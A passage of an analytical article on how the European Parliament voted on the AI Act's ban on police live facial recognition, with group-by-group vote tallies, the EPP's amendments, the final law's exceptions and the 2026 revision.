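The Commission's proposal required at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The systems also had to log when police used them, which database they searched, which images produced a match and who checked the result. Parltrack lists an amendment from the EPP's negotiators that would have deleted the whole paragraph requiring these logs. Without the logs, a court or a data protection authority would have struggled to find out whether anyone had checked a match before officers stopped someone.

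## How the votes went and what the final law kept

Before the two committees voted on 11 May 2023, the negotiators put the ban on biometric identification into a separate compromise amendment, 11A, which let opponents reject the ban and still support the rest of the bill. The co-rapporteurs had expected a close result, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. Many of the abstentions probably came from the EPP, which opposed the ban and had 29 members taking part in the final vote that day.

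Press reports gave that final vote, on the whole text, as 84 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), which is better evidence because it lists voters by name, has only 83 in favour.

All 23 Socialists and all 11 Greens voted for the text, as did 26 of the 29 EPP members, 14 of the 17 from Renew and two members without a group. The ECR split three to one with one abstention, while four ID members voted in favour and five abstained. Two of the Swedes who had wanted to drop the ban, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, voted against the whole bill.

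The Left was the only group in which nobody voted in favour. Its two shadow rapporteurs, Cornelia Ernst and Kateřina Konečná, and two colleagues voted against, and two others abstained. Roll calls do not record reasons, but the 16 amendments that the group tabled for the plenary suggest its objections. They included further prohibitions, a different test for which systems count as high-risk, and the deletion of provisions that let developers reuse personal data in supervised trials or process sensitive data to look for bias. The group was clearly not objecting to the police ban, since all 36 of its members who voted on it in June supported it.

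### The bargain over recordings

The EPP's one gain in the negotiations was that police could still search recordings for people connected with a serious crime if a judge approved. This was looser than a total ban but stricter than the Commission's proposal, which had not required a judge's approval for such searches. The text also defined serious crimes by a list in the EU treaties that covers terrorism, drug trafficking and computer crime, but not murder as such.

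In return, the groups had reportedly agreed not to table rival amendments in the plenary. The European Conservative, a magazine, mentioned "the breakdown of an agreement prohibiting new amendments" but did not give its terms or name the groups it bound.

The EPP already had its concession on recordings when it lost the vote on live identification. Agence Europe's report on the May committee vote described this exception as part of the text that the committees had just adopted, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) found no further changes between that version and the one that passed the plenary. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* therefore cannot be right in dating the concession to after the committee vote, as if it had made up for the EPP's defeat.

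The EPP nevertheless tabled amendments on live identification by the 7 June deadline. In the plenary debate, Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's exceptions balanced and targeted, and Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting ideology before the safety of children. Their opponents complained more about the breach of the agreement than about the content of the amendments. Brando Benifei said after the vote that the EPP had tried to "politicise" the issue, and added, "It's better to respect pacts. Otherwise, you lose face" (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*).

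Benifei's charge is plausible but hard to judge without the terms of the pact. The EPP had always been open about its opposition to the ban. Members acting outside their groups also tabled three amendments that would have added prohibitions to the same article, and most Socialists voted for at least two of them. If the pact covered everyone who had backed the committee text, the EPP may not have been alone in breaking it.

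### The EPP's three amendments

Amendment 802 would have rewritten the ban itself to let police use live identification where strictly necessary to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or find and prosecute suspects. The suspects' offences had to be on the European arrest-warrant list and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso described this last exception as covering criminals "wanted under a European arrest warrant", but the amendment did not require a warrant.

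Amendment 801, a fallback, would have left the ban in place but added an article letting each member state authorise live identification, with prior approval, for nearly the same purposes. It omitted the arrest-warrant list, so police could have looked for the perpetrator of any offence with a maximum sentence of three years or more. Amendment 800 would have added a paragraph to the preamble with the argument that benefits to society and to children's safety could in extraordinary circumstances outweigh the risks.

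These texts covered missing adults more clearly than the Commission's proposal but left out threats to life other than terrorism, so they were not quite the return to that proposal that Agence Europe described. They were also narrower than the amendments Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune had tabled in 2022, which added threats to critical infrastructure.

Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 14 czerwca 2023 r* (2024), list the totals and the names. The committees' ban on live identification was voted on first and passed by 335 to 235, with 49 abstentions, so amendment 802 fell without a vote. The committees' limits on recordings passed more easily, by 397 to 193, with 30 abstentions.

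The EPP had asked Parliament to vote on amendment 801 in three parts, presumably because an exception for missing children was easier to support than one for suspects. The first part, which contained the opening sentence and the exception for missing people, failed by 268 to 300, with 48 abstentions. The exceptions for terrorism and suspects then fell because they depended on the opening sentence. Parliament therefore never voted on an exception for terrorist attacks alone. Amendment 800 failed by 233 to 327, with 59 abstentions.

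| Group | Ban on live identification (for–against–abstaining) | Exception for missing people (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 15–133–2 | 143–2–3 |
| Socialists | 114–12–3 | 17–112–1 |
| Renew | 57–20–15 | 21–64–6 |
| Greens/EFA | 66–0–0 | 1–64–0 |
| ECR | 15–19–25 | 20–9–32 |
| ID | 11–38–0 | 44–2–3 |
| The Left | 36–0–0 | 1–34–0 |
| No group | 21–13–4 | 21–13–3 |
| Total | 335–235–49 | 268–300–48 |

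### Who broke ranks

National delegations explain most of the defections. Fourteen of the 15 EPP members who voted for the ban were Poles, including Jerzy Buzek and Radosław Sikorski. Most belonged to Civic Platform, which was then in opposition in Poland, and researchers had found Pegasus spyware on the phone of one of the party's senators. That may have made them warier of police surveillance than their colleagues from governing parties.

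Among the Socialists, five Swedes, five Romanians and two Finns voted against the ban, and three Danes abstained. In Renew, 20 members voted against it, including five Dutch, four Czech and four French members, and 15 abstained, 14 of them elected in France. The four members who had not signed their groups' 2022 amendments on police cameras did not vote for the ban either. Morten Løkkegaard and Ondřej Kovařík voted against it, and Sandro Gozi and Christel Schaldemose abstained.

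The votes of Peter Pollák, a Slovak EPP member, are harder to understand. He had proposed deleting all three of the Commission's exceptions, but he voted against the ban and then abstained on the exception for missing people.

The majority against exceptions was much smaller than the majority for the ban. About 40 members voted for the ban and then, in the same sitting, for the exception for missing people. They included all 14 Poles from the EPP, seven Spanish members of Renew and eight members of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which sat in ID. Markus Buchheit, one of the eight AfD members, told The European Conservative that support for live facial recognition showed how "authoritarian" many EPP members had become, although he had voted for the exception himself.

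The EPP also lacked votes on the right. The exception lost by 32 votes, and 32 ECR members abstained, most of them from Poland's governing Law and Justice party. Kosma Złotowski was among them, although his 2022 amendment had allowed searches for any missing person. If all 32 had voted in favour, the vote would have been tied, and Parliament treats a tied amendment as rejected. One more vote would then have been enough, and roughly 25 of the EPP's own members did not take part. Nine ECR members voted against the exception, including Rob Rooken, who had wanted a full ban from the start.

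The first part of amendment 801 was the easiest of the three to support, so support for it doesn't show that Parliament had a hidden majority for police exceptions in general. In committee, Złotowski's group had tried to delete the exception for suspects, so a vote on that part could easily have gone worse for the EPP.

### What else Parliament decided that day

Supporters of a wider ban also lost narrowly. The Left proposed prohibiting automated behaviour surveillance, and members outside the group tabled an identically worded amendment. The proposal failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions. The Pirate member Patrick Breyer regretted this result in *Historic vote* (2023) but called the ban on live face surveillance a historic success. None of The Left's other amendments that reached a vote won more than 130 votes.

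Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent it back to the committees for negotiations with the Council. The first trilogue took place that evening. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*, Benifei expected the EPP to be "entirely constructive" in the talks. But the co-rapporteurs had to defend a full ban against 27 governments that wanted exceptions, and the EPP, Parliament's largest group, agreed with the governments.

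### What the trilogue restored

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament gave up the full ban on live identification and the ban on most searches of recordings. It also gave up the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, but kept one for workplaces and schools, with an exception for medical and safety uses. Parliament also kept the ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

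Article 5(1)(h) of the final law prohibits police from using live identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes.

| Purpose | Commission, 2021 | EPP amendment 802, 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Potential crime victims, including missing children | Missing people, including children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person |
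| Preventing harm | Imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks | Terrorist attacks | Imminent threats to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist attacks |
| Finding suspects | 32 categories of offence, maximum sentence of at least three years | The same | 16 categories of offence, maximum sentence of at least four years |

The EPP got more in December than it had asked for in June on the first two purposes, but less on the third. The 16 categories of crime include murder, rape, terrorism and drug trafficking. The list no longer includes fraud and product counterfeiting, which were the hardest uses to defend. The Council and the EPP's negotiators had wanted critical infrastructure in the article, but it appears only in the preamble, and only where its disruption would put people's lives or safety in imminent danger.

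The conditions are also stricter than those in the Commission's 2021 proposal and fill its main gaps. Police may use a system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though registration can wait in an emergency. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use. In urgent cases, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also report each use to the national market-surveillance and data-protection authorities.

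As in the Commission's proposal, the exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to allow them. Breyer had warned that governments would treat exceptions as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

A separate article, 26(10), covers biometric identification on recordings, and its rules are much looser than those in Parliament's version. Police who use it to search for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start. The offence need not be serious. They need no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, for example when they run a thief's face from a shop's camera through a database. The law forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person.

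Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote, a site that compiles the Parliament's voting records, the EPP voted 153 to 1 in favour, the Socialists 129 to 0, Renew 80 to 2 and the Greens 58 to 6. The ECR voted 38 to 8 in favour and ID 41 to 1, both with more than ten abstentions. The Left voted 21 to 4 against. Members could only accept or reject the whole law, so the count does not show how many disliked the exceptions. But since only 46 members voted against, few of the 335 who had voted for a full ban thought losing it was a reason to reject everything else.

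### How the Commission reads the exceptions

In February 2025, as the ban took effect, the Commission published guidelines on all the prohibited practices. They do not bind the courts, but police forces and national regulators are likely to follow them. Under the guidelines, the three purposes for which police may use live biometric identification are a closed list, and Article 5 does not itself authorise any police use. Without a national law that meets the article's conditions, every live use for law enforcement in a public place is unlawful.

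The law defines live identification only as identification "without a significant delay". The Commission's test is whether the person is likely to have left the place where the camera filmed them; if so, the delay is certainly significant. Police who scan a square and get a match while the demonstrators are still there are using a live system, even if the software takes several minutes. If they compare the same pictures with a register the next morning, the ban on live identification does not apply. This is a sensible reading of "live", but it means that a peaceful demonstrator's exposure to identification depends mostly on how long the police wait.

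### The 2026 revision

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus" package. Agence Europe listed the members who would negotiate the changes.

| Group | LIBE | IMCO |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | Axel Voss | Arba Kokalari, rapporteur |
| Socialists | Kristian Vigenin | Brando Benifei |
| Renew | Michael McNamara, rapporteur | Svenja Hahn |
| Greens/EFA | Markéta Gregorová | Kim van Sparrentak |
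| The Left | Pernando Barrena Arza | Leïla Chaibi |
| ECR | None listed | Piotr Müller |
| Patriots for Europe | Jaroslav Bžoch | Virginie Joron |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Mary Khan | None listed |

The last two groups formed after the 2024 election, mostly from parties to the right of the EPP. Patriots for Europe includes the National Rally, and Europe of Sovereign Nations includes the AfD. Four of the fourteen negotiators from 2023 returned: Voss, Benifei, Hahn and van Sparrentak. Kokalari's appointment was the most striking change because she had once proposed deleting the ban on live identification.

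She and McNamara did not use the revision to reopen the question. The Commission had not proposed any change to Article 5. In their March 2026 report, the European Parliament's committees asked to add a ban there on "nudification" apps that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed on a text that included such a ban and left the police exceptions unchanged.

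The requirement that police seek approval for identifying people in recordings ("post" identification) is one of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The deal on the revision postponed those rules to December 2027 for systems of this kind.
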